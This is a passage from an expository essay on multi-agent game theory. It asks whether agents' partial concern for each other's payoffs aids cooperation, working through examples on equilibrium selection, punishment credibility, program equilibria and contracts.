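A constructed example shows how Corts's second claim can hold. Agent A can lend agent B a machine, which lowers A's payoff by 1. At the same time, B chooses between a small job and a big one. The big job benefits B only if B has the machine, and it disrupts A's work, lowering A's payoff by 9.

| | B does the small job | B does the big job |
|---|---|---|
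| A keeps the machine | 10, 3 | 1, 0 |
| A lends the machine | 9, 6 | 0, 11 |

If A is selfish, it keeps the machine, B does the small job, and the total payoff is 13. If both agents have θ = 1/2, A's best action is to lend whatever B does, because lending lowers A's payoff by 1 and raises B's by at least 3. Given the loan, B prefers the big job, since its own gain of 5 exceeds half of A's loss of 9. The total falls to 11, even though there is only one equilibrium and each agent knows what the other will do. It falls because A cares enough about B to make itself vulnerable, while B cares too little about A to refrain from taking advantage. The same thing happens for any common weight between 1/3 and 5/9. Above 5/9, B sticks to the small job and the total rises to 15.

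A developer who raises θ step by step could therefore see results get worse before they get better. Milchtaich shows that this can happen even in symmetric games. In one variant of rock–scissors–paper with a single equilibrium, each player's payoff falls from about −0.41 when both are selfish to about −0.46 as the common weight approaches 1/2.

Milchtaich's main result covers symmetric games in which the equilibrium shifts smoothly as everyone's weight on others' payoffs rises together. If the equilibrium strategy is stable, payoffs can only rise or stay the same. Stable here means roughly that if the players switched one after another to a slightly different strategy, they would on average lose by switching. The equilibrium in the perverse rock–scissors–paper game is unstable, so agents might never settle there.

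This answers the rock–scissors–paper case well but Corts poorly. The theorem follows one equilibrium as it moves, but the studying equilibrium in the exam game doesn't move. The damage comes from a separate equilibrium that appears at θ = 1/2 and is also stable above that weight. The lending game falls outside the theorem because it is asymmetric. Milchtaich also warns that altruism can still make everyone worse off if stability means only that agents settle on a strategy under replicator dynamics, a standard model in which strategies that earn more than average spread.

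These problems do not arise in some important games. Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023), in *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest*, study rivals who spend resources to win a prize, each with a chance of winning equal to its share of the spending. They prove that the contestants can only gain from mutual altruism. In the basic contest, if the prize is worth 100, two selfish rivals spend 25 each, while two who put weight θ on each other's payoffs spend 25 × (1 − θ) each. At θ = 1/2, each spends half as much as a selfish rival for the same even chance of winning.

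### When only some of the agents care

So far both agents have had the same weight. But a population may contain some agents with full concern and others with none, as would happen if one developer built considerate agents and another did not. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (Hill, Brown and Paarporn, 2024) analyses very large populations of this sort. The selfish agents maximise their own payoffs, and the altruists choose whichever action raises the population's average payoff.

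They prove that altruists can lower average welfare only if welfare is a convex function of the share of agents who cooperate, meaning that each additional cooperator does more good, or less harm, than the one before. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, welfare is convex exactly when fear exceeds temptation, the same condition that produces a stag hunt. If welfare is concave, altruists can only help.

Their example has T = 22, R = 21, P = 20 and S = 1. The average payoff is 20 if everyone defects and 21 if everyone cooperates, but a lone cooperator among defectors gets only 1. If at least 47 per cent of the population are altruists, one equilibrium has exactly 47 per cent of the population cooperating and an average payoff of about 16, a fifth lower than among selfish agents. The altruists are indifferent at this equilibrium, and a few more cooperators would lead the rest of them to cooperate, so it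 is unstable in much the way Milchtaich describes.

The harm can also occur at a stable equilibrium. Suppose half the population are altruists and all of them cooperate. The selfish half still defects, and each altruist still prefers to cooperate, because once more than 47 per cent of the population cooperates, each additional cooperator raises the average payoff. This equilibrium is stable, and its average is also 16, with altruists getting 11 each and selfish agents 21. By the same formula, if all the altruists cooperate, the average stays below 20 until they make up more than 94 per cent of the population. They could avoid the loss by all defecting, which is also an equilibrium.

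Researchers have studied similar effects in traffic, usually by measuring the price of anarchy, the ratio of total delay in the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible total delay. According to *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2020), if delays can increase steeply enough with traffic, a mixture of altruistic and selfish drivers has a higher price of anarchy than selfish drivers alone. Even a very small share of selfish drivers can be enough, on a network with only three links. *The Impact of Tribalism on Social Welfare* (2019) describes earlier research as finding that altruism often raises the price of anarchy. This can happen because the price of anarchy depends only on the worst equilibrium, and concern can add equilibria, as it does in the exam game.

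Those are worst cases over whole classes of networks, and the results for simpler networks are reassuring. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) covers games in which each driver picks a single road and delay increases linearly with traffic. If a share *s* of the drivers are fully altruistic and the rest are selfish, the price of anarchy is at most (4 − 2*s*)/(3 − *s*). This bound falls from 1.33 with no altruists to 1.2 when half the drivers are altruistic and 1 when all are. Hill and colleagues also note that altruism is guaranteed to help in large-scale traffic when every driver gives some weight to the effect on others. In traffic, then, a mixture of caring and selfish drivers is riskier than moderate concern shared by all.

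### Beliefs about the other agent's concern

Even when all agents care about each other's payoffs, each may be unsure how much the others care. Hashidate, in a draft dated September 2026, models a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent knows the weight it puts on the other's payoff, but knows only the distribution from which the other agent's weight is drawn.

His starting point, a result about agents that know each other's weights, needs a correction. In the printed version, low weights sustain cooperation and high weights produce defection when fear exceeds temptation. But at θ = 0 the game is an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, so defection is dominant. Checking the best replies gives the opposite order. Defection is dominant below the lower threshold, cooperation is dominant above the higher one, and between them both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equilibria. The error seems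 to come from the equilibrium in which both agents randomise, where the probability of cooperation does fall as weights rise. The printed result extends this pattern to weights for which no such equilibrium exists.

The analysis of uncertain agents does pass the check. Hashidate's main example has payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −2, which is the 4, 3, 2, 0 dilemma with 2 subtracted throughout. An agent that expects the other to cooperate with probability *q* should cooperate if its own weight is at least

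θ = (2 − *q*)/(2 + *q*)

Suppose that weights are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 and that everyone knows this. If agents expect no cooperation, the formula implies that an agent needs a weight of 1 to cooperate, and practically no one does. If they expect full cooperation, an agent needs a weight of at least 1/3, and everyone cooperates. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, even though the payoffs and the distribution of weights are the same in each case. Hashidate concludes that cooperation here is as much a coordination problem as a matter of altruism.

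In this example the bad equilibrium is unstable. If agents expect 10 per cent of others to cooperate, 14 per cent will find cooperating worthwhile. If they then expect 14 per cent, 20 per cent will, and repeated adjustment leads to full cooperation. But this result depends heavily on the absence of nearly selfish agents. If the weights are instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, which lowers the average from 2/3 to 1/2, cooperation shrinks with each adjustment. When agents expect everyone to cooperate, only two thirds do, then a half, then 40 per cent, then a third, falling towards zero. Universal defection is now the only symmetric equilibrium, even though two thirds of the agents would willingly cooperate with an agent certain to do the same.

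When temptation exceeds fear, an agent instead needs more concern to resist exploiting others the more it expects them to cooperate. Hashidate shows that this case has only one symmetric equilibrium, but agents may still struggle to find it. In his example with payoffs of 10, 5, 1 and 0, the equilibrium rate of cooperation is about 57 per cent, but agents that respond to the last observed rate end up alternating between about 50 and 64 per cent.

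Hashidate also argues that agents need confidence in their beliefs. An agent that fears it has misjudged the other's concern will act on a more pessimistic estimate, and this can prevent cooperation that the original estimate would support. The argument makes sense for the stag hunt. An agent with θ = 1/2 should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 67 per cent likely to do so. If it estimates 70 per cent but lowers the figure to 60 to be safe, it defects.

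However, Hashidate derives the result for the 10, 5, 1, 0 game using a shortcut that he calls an approximation, and his own cutoffs imply the reverse. In that game, an agent with θ = 1/2 cooperates only if it puts the probability that the other agent will cooperate below about 58 per cent, so pessimism makes it more willing to cooperate. Lack of confidence is a real threat where fear dominates, but Hashidate's numbers do not measure that threat.

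No one has yet tested the two self-fulfilling equilibria directly in an experiment. Charness and colleagues raised R from 3 to 6, but temptation exceeded fear in every treatment except the last, where they were equal. Hashidate suggests checking whether groups playing the same fear-dominated game cluster at high and low rates of cooperation instead of around one average.

### Full concern, talk and conventions

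One reply is that the problems arise because concern is only partial, so developers should give agents full concern. This works in the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma, where cooperation becomes dominant, and in the lending game. It almost works in the undercutting game, where a fully caring agent can never lower the total by choosing 10. It doesn't help in the exam game, where full concern makes the bad equilibrium easiest to fall into, and it helps little with the two cars, which still have to decide who yields. Full concern always removes disagreement about which equilibrium is better. With partial concern, each car still prefers to be the one on the motorway, by 4 × (1 − θ) in utility.

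Agents that can communicate are more likely to coordinate, but how much communication helps depends on whether an agent would gain by misstating its plans. In the exam game, a caring student who plans to stay idle wants the other to stay idle too. Such a student has no reason to claim to be studying, so "I will study" is believable. In the stag hunt with θ below 1, even an agent that plans to defect is better off if the other cooperates. It would announce cooperation whatever it intended, so the announcement is weak evidence of its plans. The announcement may still help by drawing both agents' attention to the better equilibrium. Hashidate lists communication, shared history and framing among the things that could align expectations.

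In the two-car game, each car wants to be the first to announce that it will take the motorway, but they can settle this by agreeing to draw lots. If θ is above 1/3, the loser has no reason to ignore the result, because the beachfront is its best reply to the other car taking the motorway. In the Chicken version of the dilemma, drawing lots gives a total payoff of 5, because one agent cooperates and the other defects. Mutual cooperation would give 6, but it is not an equilibrium at these weights, so the agents would not keep to it even if they agreed to it beforehand.

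A convention can replace the conversation. For example, the car with the lower registration number could take the beachfront. Selfish cars would ignore this rule, but cars with θ above 1/3 would follow it without enforcement and reach the best total of 8. Neither partial concern nor a convention could achieve this alone, which is probably the best reply to Corts. Letting one agent move first could also break the tie.

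But a convention works only among agents that share it. Independently developed agents may have learned different conventions, as the two fine-tuned models did in the ambulance test, and a game new to all of them may have no convention. A convention can also lead agents to a poor equilibrium. If every agent in the undercutting game supplies quality 4 by convention, then 4 is each agent's best reply at any θ between 1/3 and 1, and an agent that switched to 5 alone would lower its payoff from 4 to 2.

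## The view that concern for others makes threats less credible

Agents with partial concern for each other may agree on an outcome that each would later gain by abandoning, such as mutual cooperation in the Chicken version of the dilemma. If they expect to meet again, they can protect the agreement by threatening to retaliate against a breach. But an agent that cares about the other is less willing to harm it by retaliating. On the third view, concern reduces the temptation to break an agreement but also weakens the threat needed to counter the remaining temptation, and the second effect can outweigh the first.

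### Punishing a refusal

In the demand game, A demands 3 from B, and if B refuses, A can lower B's payoff by 4 and its own by 1. If A puts weight θ on B's payoff, punishing a refusal changes A's utility by −1 − 4θ, and letting it go changes nothing. Punishing lowers A's utility by 1 if A is selfish, by 3 at θ = 1/2 and by 5 at θ = 1. In a single play, the threat is credible only if θ is below −1/4, where A is spiteful enough to give up 1 so that B loses 4. To bind itself to punishing, A would otherwise need a penalty for backing down of more than 1 + 4θ.

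Concern for others has the opposite effect on promises, because it makes an agent more willing to keep them. In *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, Ellingsen and Johannesson studied promises and threats in experiments on the hold-up problem, in which one party pays for an investment and the other can then claim most of the proceeds. Both reduced the problem. Investors relied as much on their own threats as on their partners' promises, but the promises were more credible. Ellingsen and Johannesson explain the results with a model of people who care about fairness and consistency, in which a fair-minded person's promise to behave fairly is more believable and their threat to punish unfairness is less so.

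Concern for others makes an agent easier to threaten, as well as making its own threats less credible. In the demand game, let θ now be B's weight on A's payoff. If B refuses and A punishes, B loses 4 and A loses 1, so B's utility falls by 4 + θ. If B concedes, B loses 3 and A gains 3, so B's utility falls by only 3 − 3θ. B should therefore concede if it thinks the probability of punishment is at least (3 − 3θ)/(4 + θ). That threshold is 3/4 for a selfish B (θ = 0), 1/3 at θ = 1/2 and 0 at full concern (θ = 1).

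If one agent cannot credibly threaten the other to win a concession, the pair as a whole loses nothing, because the concession would only have transferred payoff between them. The argument against concern for others therefore has to rely on threats that protect a better outcome for both agents.

### When the only punishment is to stop cooperating

Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argue that altruists struggle to enforce agreements because they may be extremely reluctant to punish betrayals. They also argue that altruism invites exploitation, which can lead family members to act in ways that leave them all worse off. In a passage that Povey quotes, they observe that when altruism improves what agents would do without an agreement, it makes the credible punishments milder. Others may see an altruist as a "softy". According to Hwang and Bowles (2012) in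 *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, players in Bernheim and Stark's repeated game punish a partner who shirks by no longer cooperating with them.

To see how this can go wrong, suppose two agents interact repeatedly. In each round, each agent chooses an effort *x* between 0 and 1, which raises the other's payoff by *x* and lowers its own by *x*⁴/4. Their total payoff is highest when both choose 1, which gives each agent 3/4. The discount factor δ is the weight of a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now.

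In a single round, a selfish agent makes no effort. Over many rounds, two selfish agents can sustain full effort if each threatens to stop for good once the other shirks. An agent that shirks gains 1/4 once but loses 3/4 in every later round, so the threat deters shirking if δ is at least 1/4.

If both agents instead have θ = 1/8, each makes an effort of 1/2 even in a single round, because up to that point an eighth of the other's gain outweighs the agent's own loss. Measured in utility, the gain from shirking falls from 0.25 to 0.17. But the punishment falls much further, from 0.75 to 0.30 per round, because the agents still make half an effort after cooperation breaks down. They now need a δ of about 0.37 to sustain full effort, so at a δ of 0.3 only the selfish pair can cooperate fully by this method.

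A different cost function can reverse the result. If effort *x* lowers an agent's payoff by *x*²/2, the same weight of 1/8 reduces the required δ from 0.50 to 0.47. Nakao (2008), in *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?*, concludes more generally that altruism in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma reduces both the temptation to defect and the effectiveness of future punishment, and that the net effect depends on the shape of the players' cost functions.

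In the first version of the example, concern makes full cooperation harder to sustain partly because it makes failure less bad. If cooperation breaks down, the caring agents still get 0.48 each per round, whereas the selfish agents get nothing.

### A game in which everyone can punish

Povey designed a game to isolate the conflict between concern and punishment. He illustrates it with a desert island where the inhabitants sit in adjoining gardens drinking beer. They finish one at a time, and whoever finishes can either walk to the bin or throw the bottle into a neighbour's garden. A throw lowers the neighbour's payoff by 1 and raises the thrower's by π, the value of avoiding the walk. The value of π varies between 0 and 1 from turn to turn, and everyone sees it before the inhabitant decides. A throw never raises the total payoff and almost always lowers it, so in the efficient outcome nobody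 throws. Each inhabitant moves only once, but the sequence of inhabitants never ends. They all have the same δ and put the same weight θ on everyone else's payoff.

If there were only one turn, the inhabitant would throw the bottle whenever π exceeded θ. Greater concern for others would lead to fewer throws and would have no downside.

Because there are later turns, the inhabitants can threaten to punish anyone who throws a bottle. After an offence, everybody who finishes a drink throws the bottle into the offender's garden if π is above some trigger level. A low trigger level means harsh punishment, because the offender is hit on more turns. Povey calls the sequence of trigger levels a punishment path. An inhabitant who refuses to throw a bottle at the offender when required becomes the new target.

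This arrangement has to satisfy two conditions. The punishers must be willing to punish, even when π is below θ and throwing a bottle lowers their utility by θ − π. An inhabitant who refuses will receive all the later bottles in place of the original offender. Each of these bottles reduces its utility by 1 instead of θ, a difference of 1 − θ. It therefore goes along with the punishment if

θ − π ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (1 − θ) × (share of later turns with π above the trigger level)

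where δ/(1 − δ) is the present value of losing one unit on every later turn. The harshest sustainable punishment has the lowest trigger level at which this still holds. If θ is no greater than δ, that level is zero and the offender is hit on every turn.

The punishment must also be severe enough to deter the original offence. The temptation is greatest when π = 1, and throwing then raises utility by 1 − θ. Each later bottle lowers the offender's payoff by 1 but saves the punisher a walk, which the offender values at θπ. The second condition is therefore

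1 − θ ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (average of 1 − θπ over later turns, counting turns below the trigger level as zero)

A higher θ affects these conditions in three ways. It makes the offence less attractive, which Povey calls the temptation effect. At high weights it also raises the trigger level, so punishers pass up more of their chances (the willingness effect). And it makes each bottle hurt the offender less, because the offender is partly glad that the punisher was spared a walk (the severity effect). Povey compares this to a fine that the authorities spend on other people. The severity effect therefore depends on someone benefiting from the punishment. But in the demand game, punishing also lowers A's payoff, so a caring B minds the punishment more than a selfish B would.

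### Too little concern and too much

Suppose π is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.45. The table applies Povey's conditions to three weights. The margin is the expected punishment minus the gain from the most tempting offence, so the threat fails to deter when the margin is negative.

| Weight θ | Trigger level | Gain from the most tempting offence | Expected punishment | Margin |
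|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.82 | −0.18 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.63 | +0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.09 |

Selfish inhabitants punish at every opportunity, but the offence is too tempting for punishment to deter it. At θ = 0.45, inhabitants still punish at every opportunity. Each bottle hurts less than it does when they are selfish, but the temptation to offend has fallen by more.

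At θ = 0.9 there is hardly any temptation to offend, but the punishment has almost disappeared too. The inhabitants are willing to throw bottles at an offender on only 11 per cent of turns. If they threw bottles on every turn, the expected punishment would be 0.45, more than four times what they would need to deter an offence. But the threat against those who refuse to punish is too weak to make them do this. If an inhabitant refuses, the later bottles land in its own garden instead of someone else's, and it cares about the other garden nearly as much as its own.

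At this δ the efficient outcome is sustainable for weights from about 0.31 to just under 0.50. The range is wider when the inhabitants are more patient, running from 0 to about 0.74 at δ = 0.6. It shrinks when they are less patient, until at a δ of about 0.42 only one weight below 1 still works, and that weight is also about 0.42. Povey regards it as the best weight for a planner who does not know how patient the inhabitants will be, because it sustains the efficient outcome for the widest range of δ. The best weight differs for other distributions of π, but it is always at least 0.38 and less than 1.

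With full concern (θ = 1), a throw changes utility by π − 1, which is never positive, so no one is tempted to throw and no punishment is needed. If θ is slightly below 1, a little temptation remains, and punishment cannot deter it however patient the inhabitants are, because the punishment they can sustain shrinks faster than the temptation as θ approaches 1. Povey proves this both for punishments with a constant trigger level and for those that vary over time.

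He shows that selfish inhabitants can sustain the efficient outcome if δ exceeds 2/3, when π is spread evenly as above, but this condition is sufficient rather than necessary. With θ = 0, the second condition reduces to 1 ≤ δ/(1 − δ), so a δ of 1/2 is enough. The value 2/3 matters because the temptation and severity effects exactly cancel there, as long as punishers use every turn. Between 1/2 and 2/3, selfish inhabitants already keep the island clean, and some concern would add to their margin of safety.

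Povey infers that human societies may rely heavily on punishment because it is part of the best available mix, and not merely because people are too selfish to do without it. In his doctoral thesis, *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism*, Povey (2012) also simulated a population in which altruism spreads because groups with more of it do better. He found that punishment can weaken this process, so that less altruism evolves. In his model, this could leave the population better or worse off.

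### How much a failure matters

Povey's main test is whether the inhabitants can prevent every harmful throw. At δ = 0.45, inhabitants with θ = 0 and θ = 0.9 both fail it, but the selfish inhabitants (θ = 0) lose more. Inhabitants with θ = 0.9 who ignored the past would throw a bottle only when π exceeded 0.9, which happens on one turn in ten. Each such throw lowers the total payoff by 0.05 on average, so the average loss is 0.005 per turn. Even with the harshest possible punishment, the selfish inhabitants can deter only throws with π up to 0.82. The remaining throws lower the total by about 0.017 per turn, more than three times as much.

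With δ = 0.6, selfish inhabitants do better, since they prevent every throw and those with θ = 0.9 do not. Even then the caring inhabitants lose at most 0.005 per turn. Povey maintains that the loss from a failure will often be more than negligible. In this example the loss has to be small when concern is nearly full, because the only remaining offences benefit the offender almost as much as they harm the victim. A developer who could get θ up to 0.9 would have little reason to lower it to improve punishment. The argument is stronger at intermediate weights, where agents may still do considerable harm and already hesitate to punish it.

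### Other punishers and other sanctions

In Povey's game all inhabitants have the same weight, and they all know it. If weights differ, those who care less can punish offenders. In the example with δ = 0.45, an inhabitant with θ = 0.9 would refrain from the most tempting offence if slightly under a quarter of those who move later were selfish and used every turn to punish offenders. But the selfish inhabitants also need deterring, and at this δ no available punishment would stop them from throwing bottles at innocent neighbours when π is high.

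Uncertainty about weights can also help a caring agent deter others. In the demand game, an A with θ = 1/2 would benefit if B thought it was spiteful. Povey's inhabitants cannot bluff this way because they all know exactly how much the others care.

The game also allows only one kind of sanction, inflicting harm. Agents that trade or share resources can often sanction a partner by dealing with someone else. Suppose A has spare computing time each day that would be worth the same to B or C. If B breaks an agreement, A can give the time to C. This doesn't change A's utility if A cares equally about both, so its concern for them gives it no reason to hesitate.

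The same switch can deter B. If the time is worth *h* a day to whoever receives it, and B puts weight θ on C's payoff as well as A's, losing the time to C lowers B's utility by (1 − θ) × *h* each day. Suppose the breach would raise B's payoff by 1 and lower A's by just over 1, which makes it as tempting as a harmful act of that size can be. B's utility would then rise by almost exactly 1 − θ. This factor also appears in the daily loss, so it cancels, and the switch deters the breach if *h* × δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, for any θ below 1. At δ = 0.45, the time has to be worth about 1.2 a day.

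This answer works only if there is an agent C that can use the time as well as B can. When two agents have no alternative partner, as in the effort example, excluding the offender means losing the gains from cooperation, so Bernheim and Stark's difficulty applies again.

### Concern that depends on conduct

The main reply to the third view is that concern need not be constant. An agent could care about others who behave well and care less, or not at all, about those who do not. Segal and Sobel (1999) formalise this idea in *Tit for Tat*. They allow A's preferences over its own strategies to depend on B's strategy, and assume that if two of A's strategies give B the same payoff, A prefers the one that gives A more. Together with standard assumptions about choice under risk, this implies that A maximises its own payoff plus a weight times B's payoff. This is the formula for θ again, but the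 weight now depends on B's strategy and can be negative. A further assumption, which they call Reciprocal Altruism, links the weight to how kindly B's strategy treats A. With it, they prove, under some technical conditions, that A puts more weight on B's payoff if B uses a kinder strategy.

In Povey's game, a modest change in the weight is enough. Suppose again that δ = 0.45 and that the inhabitants have θ = 0.9 towards everyone who behaves properly, but only 0.5 towards an offender. They will then throw bottles at the offender whenever π exceeds 0.5, without being threatened themselves. The expected punishment is 0.13, more than the 0.10 an offender could gain. Nobody becomes spiteful, and the inhabitants care about one another as much as before unless someone offends.

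Where punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, the punisher's weight on the other agent's payoff must become negative, not just shrink, for the threat to be credible. In the demand game, A's weight has to fall below −1/4 after B refuses. If it falls to −1/2, punishing raises A's utility by 1, so the threat is credible. A could therefore give B's payoff a weight of +1/2 if B concedes and still carry out the threat if B refuses.

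The demand game also shows a danger in the reply. Segal and Sobel discuss measuring B's kindness by the highest payoff that B's strategy allows A to get. By this measure, B is kind to concede, which gives A 3, and unkind to refuse, which leaves A with 0 at best. Reciprocity based on this measure would make an extortionate demand as credible as a threat to punish a broken agreement. A designer would have to define bad conduct so that it excludes refusing to be exploited.

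People seem to punish as though their weights depended on conduct. Hwang and Bowles describe an experiment by Falk and colleagues in which subjects met only once and punishing reduced the punisher's earnings by as much as the target's. Sixty per cent of those who had cooperated still punished defectors. A constant weight could explain this only if θ were −1 or lower, which is hard to reconcile with their having just cooperated. In another experiment, by Fudenberg and Pathak, subjects punished low contributors even though the targets did not learn about it until the experiment was over, so the punishment could not change their behaviour during the game.

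But reciprocity does not remove the conflict if an unconditional concern for others remains underneath it. Hwang and Bowles model a group whose members choose how much effort, from 0 to 1, to contribute to a common project and can then punish one another. Each member weights another's payoff in proportion to

*a* + λ × (2 × other's effort − 1)

where *a* is unconditional altruism and λ is the strength of reciprocity. The second term is positive towards members who contribute more than half of the maximum and negative towards those who contribute less. Inflicting punishment lowers the punisher's own payoff, so a member punishes only if the whole expression is negative. Anybody who contributes at least (λ − *a*)/(2λ) escapes. With no altruism a member has to contribute one half to be safe, and if *a* equals λ, a member can contribute nothing and go unpunished.

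The model's formulas imply that the resulting loss can be large. Suppose each unit contributed returns 0.3 to every member of a group of four or more, a contribution of *e* lowers the contributor's payoff by *e*²/2, and λ is 0.2. If *a* is zero, members contribute 0.5, just enough to avoid punishment. As *a* rises to 0.08, the amount needed to avoid punishment falls, and contributions fall with it to 0.3, which is what selfish members would contribute if nobody could punish them. Beyond that point contributions rise, because members contribute more than they need to avoid punishment, but they don't return to 0.5 until *a* reaches about 0.67. Hwang and Bowles also prove that the range over which more altruism reduces cooperation is wider when reciprocity is stronger.

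Studies of people also offer some evidence that altruists are more reluctant to punish. Hwang and Bowles cite a study by Carpenter and colleagues in which American students who were one standard deviation more altruistic spent, on average, 0.13 standard deviations less on punishment. Gächter and Herrmann found that Russian adults who contributed more to a public good punished low contributors less, after controlling for factors such as how far each target's contribution fell short of the punisher's. Both findings are correlations, the first is small, and neither shows that groups with more altruists cooperate less.

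## The view that binding commitments matter more than preferences

In the demand game, a selfish A has no reason to punish a refusal, and a caring A has even less. But if A has bound itself to punish, its reluctance no longer matters, and B has to treat the punishment as certain. The economist Thomas Schelling built much of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) on cases like this, where someone gains by giving up some freedom to choose. According to Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), cooperative game theory had until then assumed that people could make binding agreements. Schelling asked how they do this, which helped turn the field towards games in which every promise and threat has to be credible.

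On the fourth view, the outcome of a game depends mainly on which agents can bind themselves, what they can commit to, and the order in which they commit. Selfish agents can cooperate fully if they have the right commitment devices, and even agents that care about each other may fail to cooperate without them.

### A commitment with a condition

If B binds itself to cooperate in the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma whatever A does, a selfish A will defect and get 5. If B instead binds itself to match A's choice, A gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Even a selfish B would make this second commitment, because it raises B's payoff from 1 to 3.

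When agents relied only on concern for each other, both needed a weight above 2/3 to cooperate whatever the other did. With commitment, only one agent needs a way to bind itself. Once B has made its conditional commitment, A prefers cooperation at any weight above −1, so even a fairly spiteful A cooperates.

Agent B's action has to depend on agent A's, so B must know what A chooses. This is easy if A moves first and B can watch. If they move at the same time, B needs something that reveals A's choice in advance, which could be A's source code if A is a software agent.

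### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda reproduces his example for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player that switches to any other program gets at most 1, because the other player's program then defects.

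A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile, because it defects against a partner whose code differs by a single space. A more tolerant program looks for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Nobody can exploit such a program as long as its proof system proves only true statements. Its behaviour against a copy of itself is harder to predict, since each copy seems to be waiting for the other. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show that the copies cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs.

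The copies cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result from logic. It says that a system able to prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" can also prove the statement. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. If it had a proof, each copy would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The proof system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both copies cooperate. Each copy finds that proof and cooperates.

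Another design uses simulation instead of proof. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies the result. When two copies meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. Eventually one simulated copy cooperates outright, and all the copies above it do the same. If ε is 0.05, a player that always defects against this program averages 1.2, compared with the 3 it would get by cooperating. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that a program of this type and one that searches for proofs cooperate with each other, and that the pair is an equilibrium. Developers therefore don't have to agree on a single design.

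Reading each other's code does not guarantee cooperation. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, point out that two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, because neither player can do better against a program that defects regardless of its input. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states a folk theorem for program games, which says that programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure by itself. For example, A's program might cooperate only 40 per cent of the time, and only with a program that always cooperates with it. If B's program always cooperates with A's program and defects against any other, A averages 4.2 and B averages 1.2. Neither can gain by switching programs, because the other would then defect and the player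 who switched would get at most 1.

Agents will often have only partial information about each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about which program it faces. When the belief carries no information, the players face the ordinary dilemma. In their simulations, more information allowed equilibria to sustain more cooperation, and it also led to more cooperation when successful programs spread through a population.

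Even complete code may not reveal what an agent will do. The Effective Altruism Foundation gives the example of two robots that must each press a button. A robot can show the other a program that outputs "cooperate", but the other also needs to know that this program controls the robot's finger. Modern AI agents are also hard to verify because much of their behaviour comes from learned numerical weights, and nobody can prove much about these. *Policy-Conditioned Policies* proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs. An approximate interpretation gives weaker assurance than a proof, and an agent that could fool the interpreter could exploit it.

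### Contracts and compensation

A contract can make cooperation worthwhile without either agent reading the other's code. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, study contracts that transfer payoffs between agents depending on what they do. One agent proposes a contract, any other agent can veto it, and once all have accepted, the transfers happen automatically. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma, suppose a lone defector has to pay the cooperator 2.5. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 2.5 instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector yields 2.5 instead of 0. This makes cooperation dominant for both agents, and both would sign because each would get 3 with the contract and 1 without it.

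Christoffersen and colleagues also consider a game called Cleanup, in which agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents leave the river dirty. A contract that rewards an agent for each square it cleans gives that agent a reason to clean and leaves the others with more apples. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can write sufficiently detailed contracts with sufficiently large transfers, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible total payoff. This result applies to games with many steps in which every agent can see the whole situation.

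The theorem assumes perfect enforcement. In the model, a contract directly changes what agents receive, so they cannot break it. The contract may also need to specify a transfer for every combination of actions in every situation, unless the outcome reveals who deviated. Willis and colleagues see a similar burden in contracts that prescribe actions, since agents would have to say what they would agree to for every combination of actions in every situation, and might pay a drafting cost each time.

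The agent that proposes the contract can also take the whole gain. In the dilemma, A could add a signing fee of 2. A selfish B would end up with 1, the same as if it refused, while A would get 5. A caring B can do even worse. At θ = 1/2, B would cooperate with a selfish, defecting A without a contract, leaving B with 0 and A with 5. Because B values A's gains, it would accept a fee of up to 4, which leaves B with −1 and A with 7. The total payoff is 6 under either contract, but a principal would not want to send the caring agent to negotiate.

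Transfers can also settle which agent takes the worse role. Ogbo, Elgarig and Han (2020), in *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments*, model two firms that do best by adopting different technologies, one of which is more profitable. Before they choose, one firm can pay a small cost to propose a deal in which the firm with the better technology compensates the other. Anyone who accepts the deal and then breaks it owes damages. If the better role is worth *b*, the worse role *c* and arranging the deal costs *k*, a proposer that takes the better role should pay

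(*b* − *c* − *k*)/2

to leave both with the same payoff. If the two cars split up and the deal costs nothing to arrange, the motorway car pays 2 of its 6 and each ends up with 4. Two selfish cars, which would otherwise get 3 each, would accept this deal. But they would also accept any other payment between 1 and 3, so they still have to agree on the amount.

### When the committed agent makes a threat

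An agent can use the same devices for extortion. Suppose A binds itself to punish any refusal in the demand game and then chooses how much to demand. For a B with weight θ, refusing still lowers utility by 4 + θ, and conceding a demand of *d* lowers it by (1 − θ)*d*. B therefore concedes whenever

(1 − θ)*d* < 4 + θ

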